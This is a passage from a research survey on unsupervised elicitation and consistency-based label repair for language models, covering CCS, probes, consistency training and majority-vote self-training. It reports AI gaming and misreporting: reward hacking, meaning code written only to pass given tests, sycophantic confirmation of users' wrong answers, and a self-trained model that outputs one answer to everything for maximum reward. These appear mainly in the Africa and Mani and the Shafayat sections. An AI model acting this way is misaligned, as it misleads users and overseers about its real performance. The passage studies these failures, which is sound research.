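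These results are a warning for methods that rank labelings by a coherence score, such as Internal Coherence Maximization. Whether a higher score indicates greater accuracy can depend on how reliable the model's answers are. The proofs don't transfer directly, because they assume independent sources and are about whether every statement is true. A training set can be useful even with many wrong labels, so the share of correct labels matters more than whether all of them are correct.

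### Should a language model be coherent at all?

Epistemologists usually assume that people ought to have coherent beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether the same is true of language models. They distinguish irrational things, which violate norms that apply to them, from *arational* things, such as toasters, to which no such norms apply.

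Hofweber and colleagues base their answer on a stricter idea of belief than the behavioural one. For them, a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. Someone who isn't a head chef makes a mistake by believing they are one, but not by imagining it. A pretrained model's states are defective only if they predict text badly. Its training text is full of contradictions, so a model that reproduces them may be doing what its training rewarded. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that coherence norms don't generally apply to such a model.

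They think coherence norms can apply after fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers, or if developers deliberately choose true text for training. A model that aims at truth shouldn't accept both a statement and its negation, since one of them must be false. For degrees of confidence, they rely on Joyce's accuracy argument. They acknowledge that human feedback may reward what raters believe rather than what is true.

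To apply norms to confidence, they first need to define it. They add up the probabilities of all the ways a model might say yes to "Is it the case that p?", including "sure" and "indeed", and do the same for no:

confidence in p = P(yes answers) / (P(yes answers) + P(no answers))

If yes answers have a total probability of 0.6, no answers 0.2 and evasive replies 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The definition doesn't force a model's confidence in a statement and its confidence in the negation to sum to one, so a model can violate that norm. The definition also assumes that the model answers sincerely, so it would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

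ICM begins with a pretrained model, the kind that Hofweber and colleagues consider arational. If they are right, the model has no obligation to be coherent, and contradictions in its raw answers are unsurprising. Coherent labels could still be more accurate, so this isn't an objection to ICM.

Contradictions are hard to interpret even in a model tuned for truthfulness, because the model may be failing to meet a norm that applies to it or may have correctly learned contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest distinguishing these explanations by training models from scratch on text with a controlled amount of contradiction. They report that in similar experiments, the model's probabilities seemed to follow the degree of incoherence in its training data, but existing methods for changing a model's beliefs fell far short of what Bayes' rule requires.

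## Can a coherent label set describe something other than truth?

Critics of coherentism point out that a coherent system of beliefs can have equally coherent rivals. Label repair has the same problem, because a set of labels may sort statements by political leaning or by a particular person's beliefs and still obey the constraints.

Suppose a model has learned to predict what someone who thinks the Earth is flat would say:

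| Statement | Correct label | Flat-earther's label |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth is a sphere | true | false |
| The Earth is not a sphere | false | true |
| The Earth has an edge | false | true |
| A pine is a tree | true | true |
| A pine is not a tree | false | false |

Both columns obey negation and the rule that a sphere has no edge, so a solver would find nothing to repair in either. The flat-earther is also right about pines, so checking the labels about trees wouldn't show which column is the flat-earther's.

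Political leaning resembles truth less closely. If the denial of every left-wing claim is a right-wing claim, labeling left-wing claims "true" and right-wing claims "false" satisfies the negation rule. But this labeling may break entailment rules, because a left-wing claim can entail statements that belong to neither side.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to use negation to find truth inside a model. They reasoned that a model trained to imitate people may repeat a misconception even if it represents the right answer internally. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), has four steps:

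1. Write each question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing them.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This removes most of the difference that comes from the last word alone.
4. Train a *probe*, a small classifier that turns activations into a probability that the text is true.

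The model's own weights don't change, and the probe trains without gold labels. Let p⁺ be the probe's probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its probability for the "No" text. Training minimizes the average over all questions of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term on the left is the same negation penalty that other researchers use in fine-tuning. The confidence term on the right discourages answering 0.5 every time, which would trivially satisfy the consistency term.

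| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so the loss can't determine which group of texts is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading matched more gold labels. They also describe a way to choose without labels. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one must be true and the other false, so "both are true" must be false. Whichever group contains this combined statement is the false one. This would detect a complete reversal of the labels, but not labels that match a flat-earther's beliefs, because he also rejects the combination of something he believes and something he doesn't.

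Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets with six models that are now old. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. For the other five, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on gold labels. When they put absurd answers to other questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of direct answers from one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the activations contained knowledge missing from the answers. However, correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop.

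Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most. PCA on the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations reached 70.1% accuracy without a consistency term, so the term added only about one point. They took PCA's result as evidence that truth is a salient feature, meaning that a model represents it strongly enough for simple methods to find.

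### Why any yes/no pattern fits

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss doesn't favour truth over other features. Take any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss is

(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

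No probe can do better, and this one answers "yes" exactly when the question contains a z.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Any probe can be changed to give any desired pattern of answers by replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ for each question where its answer differs from the desired one. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency term stays at 0.01. The confidence term also stays the same if it measures the distance to the nearer of 0 and 1. Farquhar and colleagues made this correction because the original term favours low probabilities. For n questions, all 2ⁿ patterns of answers are therefore possible at the same loss.

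The theorems don't prove that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can represent it. Burns and colleagues had claimed only that few other features in a real language model would have the same consistency as truth, and testing that claim requires experiments.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues therefore added features to the prompts and checked what the probes learned. Most of their main results come from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, which had to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In each contrast pair, one prompt ended in "positive" and the other in "negative", instead of "Yes" and "No".

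In one test, they added "Banana" to half the prompts at random and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). PCA and another clustering method sorted the prompts by the added word. CCS did too in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values, and some of those runs sorted the prompts with 100% accuracy.

A probe that only detected "Banana" would give both texts in a pair the same probability and would have a high loss. A probe with a low loss has to favour "positive" after one word and "negative" after the other. The theorem describes this kind of probe, and it appeared in the experiment.

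Real datasets don't have random words at the end of reviews, so another test used an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random as positive or negative. CCS and the other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A single mention of her opinion had little effect with a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, but repeating it five times produced much the same result.

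Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than representing her beliefs. They therefore ran another test in which the prompt never stated her opinion on the final question. The examples showed Alice sorting texts by topic. She answered correctly unless the topic was a company, when her dislike of capitalism led her to answer wrongly. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer, though CCS did relatively well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly still gave the correct topic, so this result is weaker than the other two.

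A probe trained on gold labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still encoded the correct answers. The unsupervised methods picked out a more prominent feature instead.

Even an ordinary instruction to interpret questions literally improved Chinchilla's results on TruthfulQA. Without gold labels, a researcher would have no principled way to choose between prompts.

Unlike CCS, which may settle on any feature in the activations, a MaxSAT solver starts from the model's answers. That helps if the answers follow the truth, but if they consistently follow a speaker's opinion, the solver leaves them unchanged.

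### Political leaning instead of facts

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, published in February 2026 by Callum Canavan, Aditya Shrivastava and colleagues, tests a wider range of methods on more realistic data. The methods include CCS, PCA, direct questions and bootstrapping, which reuses a model's earlier answers as examples in its prompts. The researchers also trained probes on gold labels for the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers, then applied them to harder tasks. Most of the tests used Llama 3.1 8B.

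For GSM8K math problems, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. The researchers attached one of three cues to a solution picked at random, so the cue carried no information about which solution was correct.

| Cue | What the researchers changed | Effect on most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Added a line that a professor had given the same answer as one solution | Accuracy fell by more than 10 points |
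| Punctuation | Altered the punctuation of one solution | Accuracy stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | Put one solution in the past or future tense | Accuracy stayed within 2 points |

A method that always followed the professor would be right half the time. If a method is normally 80% accurate and follows the professor on a third of the questions, its accuracy falls to 70%, so a 10-point loss can mean that the cue decided a third of the answers. The drop shows that the methods can't separate the concept of a correct solution from an expert's opinion. It doesn't prove that the model lacks that concept, because following a professor is often sensible, since professors usually do better than chance at mathematics.

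The LIAR dataset, which contains political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, gives less reason to follow the cue, because factual correctness and political leaning were uncorrelated in this version. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels matched leaning better than correctness. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the labels still matched leaning better for every method except those that combined many PCA probes. An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many of these statements are correct, but ignorance alone would lead to scattered errors rather than labels that follow political leaning.

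Most methods also picked up the wrong feature in comments from a news site, labeling them by whether they were toxic even when the prompt asked whether they were sexually explicit. Only bootstrapping avoided this, but it had failed on LIAR, where the combined PCA probes had succeeded. No method avoided the wrong feature on both datasets.

### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

Someone labeling a model's answers doesn't know in advance how many are correct, so the set may be unbalanced. This could be a particular problem for CCS, which subtracts one average from the texts ending in "True" and another from those ending in "False". If every claim in the set is false, every text ending in "True" is wrong and every text ending in "False" is right. Subtracting each group's average should then remove the difference between right and wrong along with the difference between the two words.

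The results on GSM8K only partly fit this prediction. CCS and PCA did much worse when all the training solutions were correct than when half were. But when all the solutions were incorrect, they did at least as well as with a balanced set, which the researchers call surprising.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) also tested whether methods could recognize malicious sequences of computer commands after training mostly on safe ones. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random safe sequence higher than a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. With training sets that were 99% or 100% safe, no method that learned from those sets scored above 0.75. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, their summary of the work, reports that scores were already low with balanced sets, partly because the methods picked up on features such as length.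 For purely unsupervised probes, the researchers used gold labels to decide which end of the scale meant "true", so results could be worse without those labels.

In another test, they mixed mathematics solutions with claims about what governments ought to do, which have no objectively correct label. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and scores near the middle to the political claims. To measure this, the researchers calculated what share of the variation in all the scores came from the mathematics:

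share = ½ Var(M) / (½ Var(M) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (m − p)²)

Var(M) and Var(P) are the variances of the mathematics and political scores, and m and p are their averages. The share is 100% if every political claim scores exactly the average mathematics score, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Every method without gold labels for these tasks stayed below 60%, although some ranked correct mathematics solutions above incorrect ones with an AUROC above 0.8.

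The methods failed in different ways. CCS learned to tell mathematics from politics, partly because the mixture was artificial. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapping ended up labeling all the politically liberal answers as correct. Such labels could pass a negation check, and training on them would teach the model a political position as fact.

### How far the results reach

The study tested prompts and probes, but it did not fine-tune a model on the labels or test Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) itself. Bootstrapping is the closest substitute for ICM, since its labels are often about as accurate. The feature in ICM's poem test was too obscure for the search to find. LIAR, by contrast, has a feature so prominent that a search for predictable labels might choose it even when the prompt asks for something else. It is still unknown whether ICM would do this on LIAR.

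The models also answered without step-by-step reasoning. All were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and newer models might follow the prompt more closely. The researchers did not test richer constraints, such as the entailment and exclusion rules in *BeliefBank*.

### Would more constraints help?

More rules would exclude some of the wrong features. Labels based on a random word at the end of a prompt, for example, would break many entailment rules. Farquhar and colleagues expect added constraints to remove such trivial features but not the beliefs of other people. A reasonably consistent person's beliefs also obey negation, entailment and exclusion, as the flat-earther's did.

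This problem is more serious if a model represents many such sets of beliefs. Burns had suggested that a model would have only a few features resembling truth, so researchers could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues reply that a model trained on internet text can be expected to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, because this helps it predict what they write.

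A team at EleutherAI, an AI research group, tried adding a paraphrase-agreement constraint to the negation constraint. It tested probes on models from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". The team trained the probes on easy questions with Alice, then measured whether they could still identify the correct answers to harder questions with Bob.

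The method looks for a direction in the activations that maximizes a weighted sum of several terms. One rewards spread between statements, and others reward agreement between paraphrases, opposite scores for negations, and separation between examples with different gold labels. Averaged over all the models' layers, the results were:

| Terms in the search | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Spread and negation | 0.611 |
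| Gold labels only | 0.63 |
| Best settings, all with spread and none with negation | 0.648 |

Paraphrase agreement may have helped slightly, but the negation term made results worse. All the differences were small, and the team concluded that the project had largely failed. The team trained the probes on a kind of text that wasn't used to fine-tune the models, which may have weakened every version. The experiment also didn't include entailment or exclusion, so it provides little evidence about them.

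Another approach is to remove the distracting feature. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the contrast pairs into groups with similar activations and subtracting each group's average. If the banana and shed prompts form separate groups, this removes the difference between them. The most salient remaining feature still may not be knowledge. When Canavan and colleagues tried the method on GSM8K with the professor's answer added, it didn't noticeably improve the accuracy of CCS or PCA.

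### Do a few gold labels help?

Gold labels can rule out a wrong concept if they include examples on which it differs from the truth. If two candidate label sets differ on half of the examples, five randomly chosen gold labels have a 97% chance of including at least one that distinguishes them. If the sets differ on only 10%, it takes 29 labels to have a 95% chance. In Mahbub and colleagues' survey experiments, four gold labels per country were enough to improve ICM's results.

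Labels from an easy task give no such assurance, because the two concepts may agree on every easy example. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe trained on number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the malicious commands, well above the methods that trained on unbalanced data. With the 8B model, it reached only 0.67, while CCS with a balanced training set reached 0.75. On LIAR, the probe also followed political leaning, and training one probe on both the easy labels and the CCS loss didn't solve the problem.

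Probes trained with gold labels can also learn the wrong concept. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three datasets in which true statements tended to lack a feature that usually accompanies truth. Many existing lie-detection probes followed such features, including whether the model was obeying its instructions and how likely its response was. They recommend training data in which truth varies separately from these features. For label repair, this would mean choosing gold examples in which, for instance, the expert is wrong or a false statement favours either political side, though researchers can only do this for rival concepts that someone has thought of.

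### Do several predictors do better than one?

If a single probe finds the wrong feature, one of many different probes might still find truth. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random probes or directions found by PCA, and tried two ways of weighting them.

The consensus method adds probes one at a time. A probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current combination on more than half the examples, and otherwise a weight of −1, which reverses its answers. Combining probes this way can reduce random errors, but if most of the probes respond to political leaning, the consensus will too.

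The other method gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy task, comparing numbers. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on this task counts about twenty times as much as one with 0.6. The method uses gold labels to favour probes that may represent truth, but this works only to the extent that success at comparing numbers carries over to the harder task.

Combining PCA probes kept the labels from following political leaning on LIAR, which no single predictor in the study did. On the news comments, toxicity still dominated. The researchers also rescaled the probes so that none dominated the sum merely because its scores varied more, but this lowered accuracy on GSM8K with the professor's answer added.

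## What happens when the model's errors are themselves consistent?

During repair, an error is detectable only where the model contradicts itself. If the model gives the same wrong answer to every form of a question that the constraints cover, the solver keeps that answer and, as in the whale example, may change correct answers to match it. The damage depends on how many of the model's errors are consistent and whether training adds more of them.

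### How common consistent errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted the errors that a model repeats when asked the same question again. For each question, they recorded the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next word, then sampled 15 more answers at random. They called a wrong first answer a *self-consistent* error if an NLI model classified all 16 answers as having the same meaning.

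They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a larger model's mistakes. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors per 100 questions, and a large one makes 5 inconsistent and also 10 self-consistent errors. The self-consistent share of errors rises from a quarter to two thirds. The models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

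Tan and colleagues also tested several error detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows each detector's AUROC for telling wrong answers from correct ones, averaged over the four models and both sets of questions. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variation among repeated answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.75 | 0.56 |
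| The model's own judgment of its answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on gold labels | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| That probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is good evidence of correctness when its errors vary from one attempt to the next. When the model gives the same wrong answer every time, agreement is slightly worse than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, because some correct answers do vary. The model's own judgment of its answers and its word probabilities also become less reliable. This is a problem for a solver that weights answers by the model's confidence, because such errors may get almost as much weight as correct answers.

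A second model can help because different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Llama wasn't necessarily right about the rest, but its answers would often have conflicted with Qwen's. Even a small second model improved detection. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, adding a probe on a three-billion-parameter Llama model raised AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and using a 70-billion-parameter model instead raised it to 0.879. Training these probes requires gold labels.

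A stable answer can still contradict the model's answers to related questions, so logical constraints would catch some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted. Their study doesn't measure how many of those errors would also remain consistent if the questions were reworded or negated, or if the model were asked about the answers' consequences.

### Answers with support from related facts

A model may abandon a correct answer under misleading context even if it otherwise gives that answer every time. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context to the prompts, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when the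 prompt included other speakers who agreed on that answer.

Xu and colleagues suspected that an answer would be more robust if the model also knew related facts, such as other details of Viana's career. For each of 2,000 facts, they collected about eight related questions with known answers and calculated

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly, and pᵢ is the share that answer related question i correctly. Suppose the model always answers the main question correctly, and answers three related questions correctly 90%, 90% and 40% of the time. The score is then 0.69. Raising the 40% to 90% would raise the score to 0.9.

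They then compared facts in the top and bottom 35% by this score, using only facts the model had always answered correctly. The table shows how far accuracy fell after one misleading message from another speaker.

| Model | Low-scoring facts | High-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 28.3% | 18.7% |

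Related knowledge therefore predicted robustness that repeated sampling couldn't reveal. The gap between the groups showed no clear trend with size across Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. However, the score counts *correct* answers to the related questions, so it requires gold labels and doesn't show that agreement alone makes an answer robust or true. A false answer supported by several other false answers might be just as hard to change.

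In the same study, Xu and colleagues taught 100 new facts to Qwen2.5-32B, then tried to make that knowledge more robust by training the model to give the same answers when other text came first. When that text was misleading, the model's accuracy was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. The training penalizes any difference between the answers with and without the extra text, whether or not the original answer is true. Xu and colleagues warn that someone could use it to protect incorrect information against correction. If a repair had flipped a correct label to false, such training would make the mistake harder to undo.

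### Seven methods on models trained to misbehave

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what consistency training does to a model that already has a bad habit. They fine-tuned seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 misbehaving models of four kinds:

- *Reward hacking*: the model games the measure of success, for example by writing code that only passes the given tests.
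- *Emergent misalignment*: after training on risky financial advice, the model gives harmful answers on other subjects too.
- *Spurious correlation*: the model rates restaurant reviews by an irrelevant cue, such as whether they mention the ambiance.
- *Sycophancy*: the model confirms a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Its training examples contained only users who were right.

Africa and Mani measured how often each model misbehaved, applied one of seven methods, and measured again. With the first five methods below, the model labels new prompts and then trains on its own labels. The last two change the training loss instead.

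| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Samples three answers and keeps the one the model finds most probable per word |
| Diverse decoding | Generates three answers in different ways and lets a ranking model choose |
| Multi-view | Keeps an answer only if it agrees with the answer in at least one other format |
| Self-refinement | Writes a draft, then an improved version |
| Self-rewarding | Writes an answer and puts the model's own score in front of it |
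| Bias-augmented training (BCT) | Trains the model to answer a prompt with a biasing cue as it answers one without |
| Activation training (ACT) | Makes the activations for those two prompts similar |

The next table covers the models with up to 20 billion parameters. Each cell shows the share of runs in which misbehaviour fell, with the average change in percentage points in brackets. The last row is a comparison in which the model trained on one unselected answer to each prompt.

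| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 44% (−2.8) | 45% (0.0) | 28% (+2.2) | 12% (+4.2) |
| Diverse decoding | 80% (−27.7) | 38% (+0.2) | 61% (−3.9) | 42% (−1.7) |
| Multi-view | 44% (−2.0) | 74% (−1.4) | 36% (+2.5) | 20% (+4.2) |
| Self-refinement | 80% (−11.6) | 76% (−5.3) | 48% (+0.1) | 24% (+7.8) |
| Self-rewarding | 40% (−1.5) | 68% (−1.9) | 60% (−2.7) | 24% (+6.0) |
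| BCT | 95% (−48.5) | 95% (−17.5) | 70% (−13.2) | 35% (+10.0) |
| ACT | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−17.2) | 30% (+9.5) | 10% (+18.8) |
| No selection | 70% (−7.1) | 80% (−0.8) | 40% (+1.2) | 30% (−0.7) |

The best methods usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but every method failed to reduce sycophancy in most runs. A run with no change counts as a failure, so a low success rate doesn't always mean that misbehaviour rose. But average sycophancy did rise with six of the seven methods.

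Results varied a lot between runs. For example, diverse decoding reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6. After correction for 28 comparisons, only six results remained statistically significant: the reductions in reward hacking and emergent misalignment with BCT and ACT, and the failures on sycophancy with self-confidence and ACT. The statistical test also assumes that runs are independent even when they share a base model, so the evidence is probably weaker than the test results indicate.

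Some of the large fall in misbehaviour after BCT and ACT could reflect a general loss of ability. Average scores on MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, were 26% after BCT and 28% after ACT, close to guessing, compared with about 52% after the other methods. However, the paper's averages by model don't fit this pattern well, so it may not be right.

Africa and Mani think that consistency training removes unstable behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. The labels that an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model produced for the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect, because a difference between two models doesn't show how stable the behaviour is within one.

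The results also depend on the starting model. BCT and ACT treat the answer to an unbiased prompt as the right one, but the sycophantic models often answered those prompts badly too. Africa and Mani contrast this with an earlier study of ordinary models, which usually answered unbiased prompts without sycophancy, so consistency training reinforced good behaviour. In their own experiments, the five labeling methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but had almost no average effect on the instruction-tuned version.

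Model size can reverse the effect. In ten runs on 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose every time, by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell every time. This result is tentative because there was only one run for each combination of model, method and misbehaviour.

### When choosing the top answer spreads an error

Several of these methods generate k candidate answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that, under a simple condition, this can make the result worse. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is bad. If η never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be bad as a random one, and increasing k never lowers that risk. If η never rises with the score, the opposite holds.

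For example, suppose half of all candidates score high and half low, and that 80% of the high-scoring ones are bad, compared with 40% of the low-scoring ones.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one scores high | Chance that the chosen answer is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 75% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 79.8% |

The highest score tends to rise with more candidates, and here higher-scoring answers are more often bad. The same reasoning applies if "bad" means "false", so a model that is most confident when it is wrong will select its own errors.

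In the experiments, however, the score was usually only weakly related to misbehaviour. For most combinations of method and misbehaviour, η varied by less than ten points. With diverse decoding on a 70-billion-parameter model, for example, between 47% and 56% of answers were reward hacking at every level of the score. According to the theorem, selection should therefore make little difference, yet some models changed a lot after training. Africa and Mani also varied k for three methods on one model. Using a single candidate, which involves no selection, worked best or nearly best. Self-rewarding reduced reward hacking by 22% with one candidate and not at all with eight.

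Africa and Mani trained models on their own most probable answers without any scoring or selection. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as the best labeling methods did. Much of the effect seems to come from training on self-generated text, not from making it consistent. But diverse decoding and BCT reduced reward hacking by 29 and 34 points more than training without selection did. Africa and Mani suggest that the labels as a whole differ from the model's usual output and that this shift changes its behaviour, but they leave the full explanation open.

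A test with labels from other models supports the idea that the source of the labels matters. Reward hacking fell further when labels from an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model replaced half of the consistency labels, but most of the improvement disappeared when the replacements came from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model. Better labelers therefore don't always produce better training results, although this test covered only one model and one kind of misbehaviour.

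Sycophancy may work differently. Training without selection barely changed its average rate, while four of the five labeling methods raised it by 4 to 8 points. Africa and Mani conclude that selection or refinement contributes to the increase, but the evidence for this is weaker. Only the multi-view method differed significantly from training without selection, and some methods sampled answers more randomly, which could account for part of the difference. The scores for sycophantic answers were mostly uninformative, so the theorem doesn't explain why choosing the most confident answer would make sycophancy worse. Still, selecting answers with an independent reward model gave a similar pattern, and sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs.

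### What carries over to logical repair

These methods make a model agree with itself across samples, formats or prompts, but none of them enforces logical constraints, so the percentages don't predict what would happen after a MaxSAT repair. Logical constraints could expose some of the errors that these methods strengthened. Suppose a sycophantic model agrees that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. A common divisor must divide both numbers, so this answer conflicts with the statement that 8 doesn't divide 18. If the model also accepts that statement, a solver can detect the contradiction.

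The theorem doesn't apply directly to a solver either, because it assumes independent answers to one prompt, while a solver chooses among labelings of many linked statements. But the two cases are closely parallel, because a repair that keeps the more confident of two conflicting answers lowers accuracy if that answer is usually the wrong one.

The comparison without selection matters most for label repair. Repaired labels are mostly the model's own answers, so training on them could change the model even if the repair contributed nothing. Experiments therefore need a second model trained on the unrepaired labels. Akyürek and colleagues made this comparison for Deductive Closure Training, and Li and colleagues made it for generator-validator training. In both cases, the consistency step accounted for much of the gain.

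### Models that approve their own mistakes

Generator-validator training keeps an answer if the same model later judges it correct. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured a similar kind of agreement, namely whether a model applies a concept the same way when producing an output and when evaluating it. The 10 frontier models they tested across 491 concepts differed substantially. On medical material with physician-validated mistakes, the more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes. A lay summary of the paper describes these as systematic mistakes that the models repeat.

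A model that misjudges when a treatment is safe may recommend it and then approve the recommendation. A less consistent model will sometimes reject its own error. Suppose two models each make 10 mistakes in 100 answers, and only approved answers become training labels. If the more consistent model approves nine of its mistakes and the other approves six, their labels will contain nine and six errors. The less consistent model will probably also reject more correct answers, so its labels aren't necessarily more accurate.

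Pal and colleagues found the opposite tendency in their diabetes test. The two studies measure different kinds of consistency. Both only compare models with one another, so neither shows what happens when training makes a particular model more consistent.

### Repeated training on majority answers

Training can also turn inconsistent errors into consistent ones. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right with probability p. The majority of three independent answers is then right with probability 3p² − 2p³. If each round of training moves p to that value, small leads grow quickly:

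| Round | Question that starts at 60% | Question that starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |

If the model starts with 60% accuracy on 70% of the questions and 40% on the rest, its average accuracy rises from 54% to 69%. But it now answers the remaining 30% of the questions wrong almost every time, so asking again no longer reveals those errors.

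Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, using reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 mathematics problems. The program used the most common final answer to each problem as its label and rewarded the solutions that reached it. The updated model then produced the next labels.

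With two of the three training sets, accuracy on separate competition problems peaked at about the same level as with gold labels. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy rose at a similar rate at first. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy with gold labels, and then collapsed. Peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's with all three sets. This is further evidence that agreement often tracks correctness at the start of training.

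After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. If 20 of 32 solutions agree, the average reward is about 0.63. A model that gives the same answer to everything earns the maximum reward of 1 without solving anything. Agreement rose sharply just as accuracy fell, so someone tracking only agreement would have thought training was going well. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH, an easier set, when the model trained on the problems more than twice.

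Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies, the simplest of which is to stop training early. Gold labels for 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, were enough to find a stopping point close to the peak on the other test sets.

Another remedy is to take majority answers from the original model once and never update them. This kept training stable and gave about the same accuracy as updating the labels. The model can't increase its reward by changing the majority answer, but a wrong majority answer remains a label throughout training.

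They also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, which they selected without gold labels by choosing the problems with the strongest majority. Training remained stable through three passes over the data, and accuracy was comparable to that of gold-label training on all of DAPO. However, this filter keeps consistent errors, because they have strong majorities too. It probably works best when the model is usually right on problems where its answers agree.

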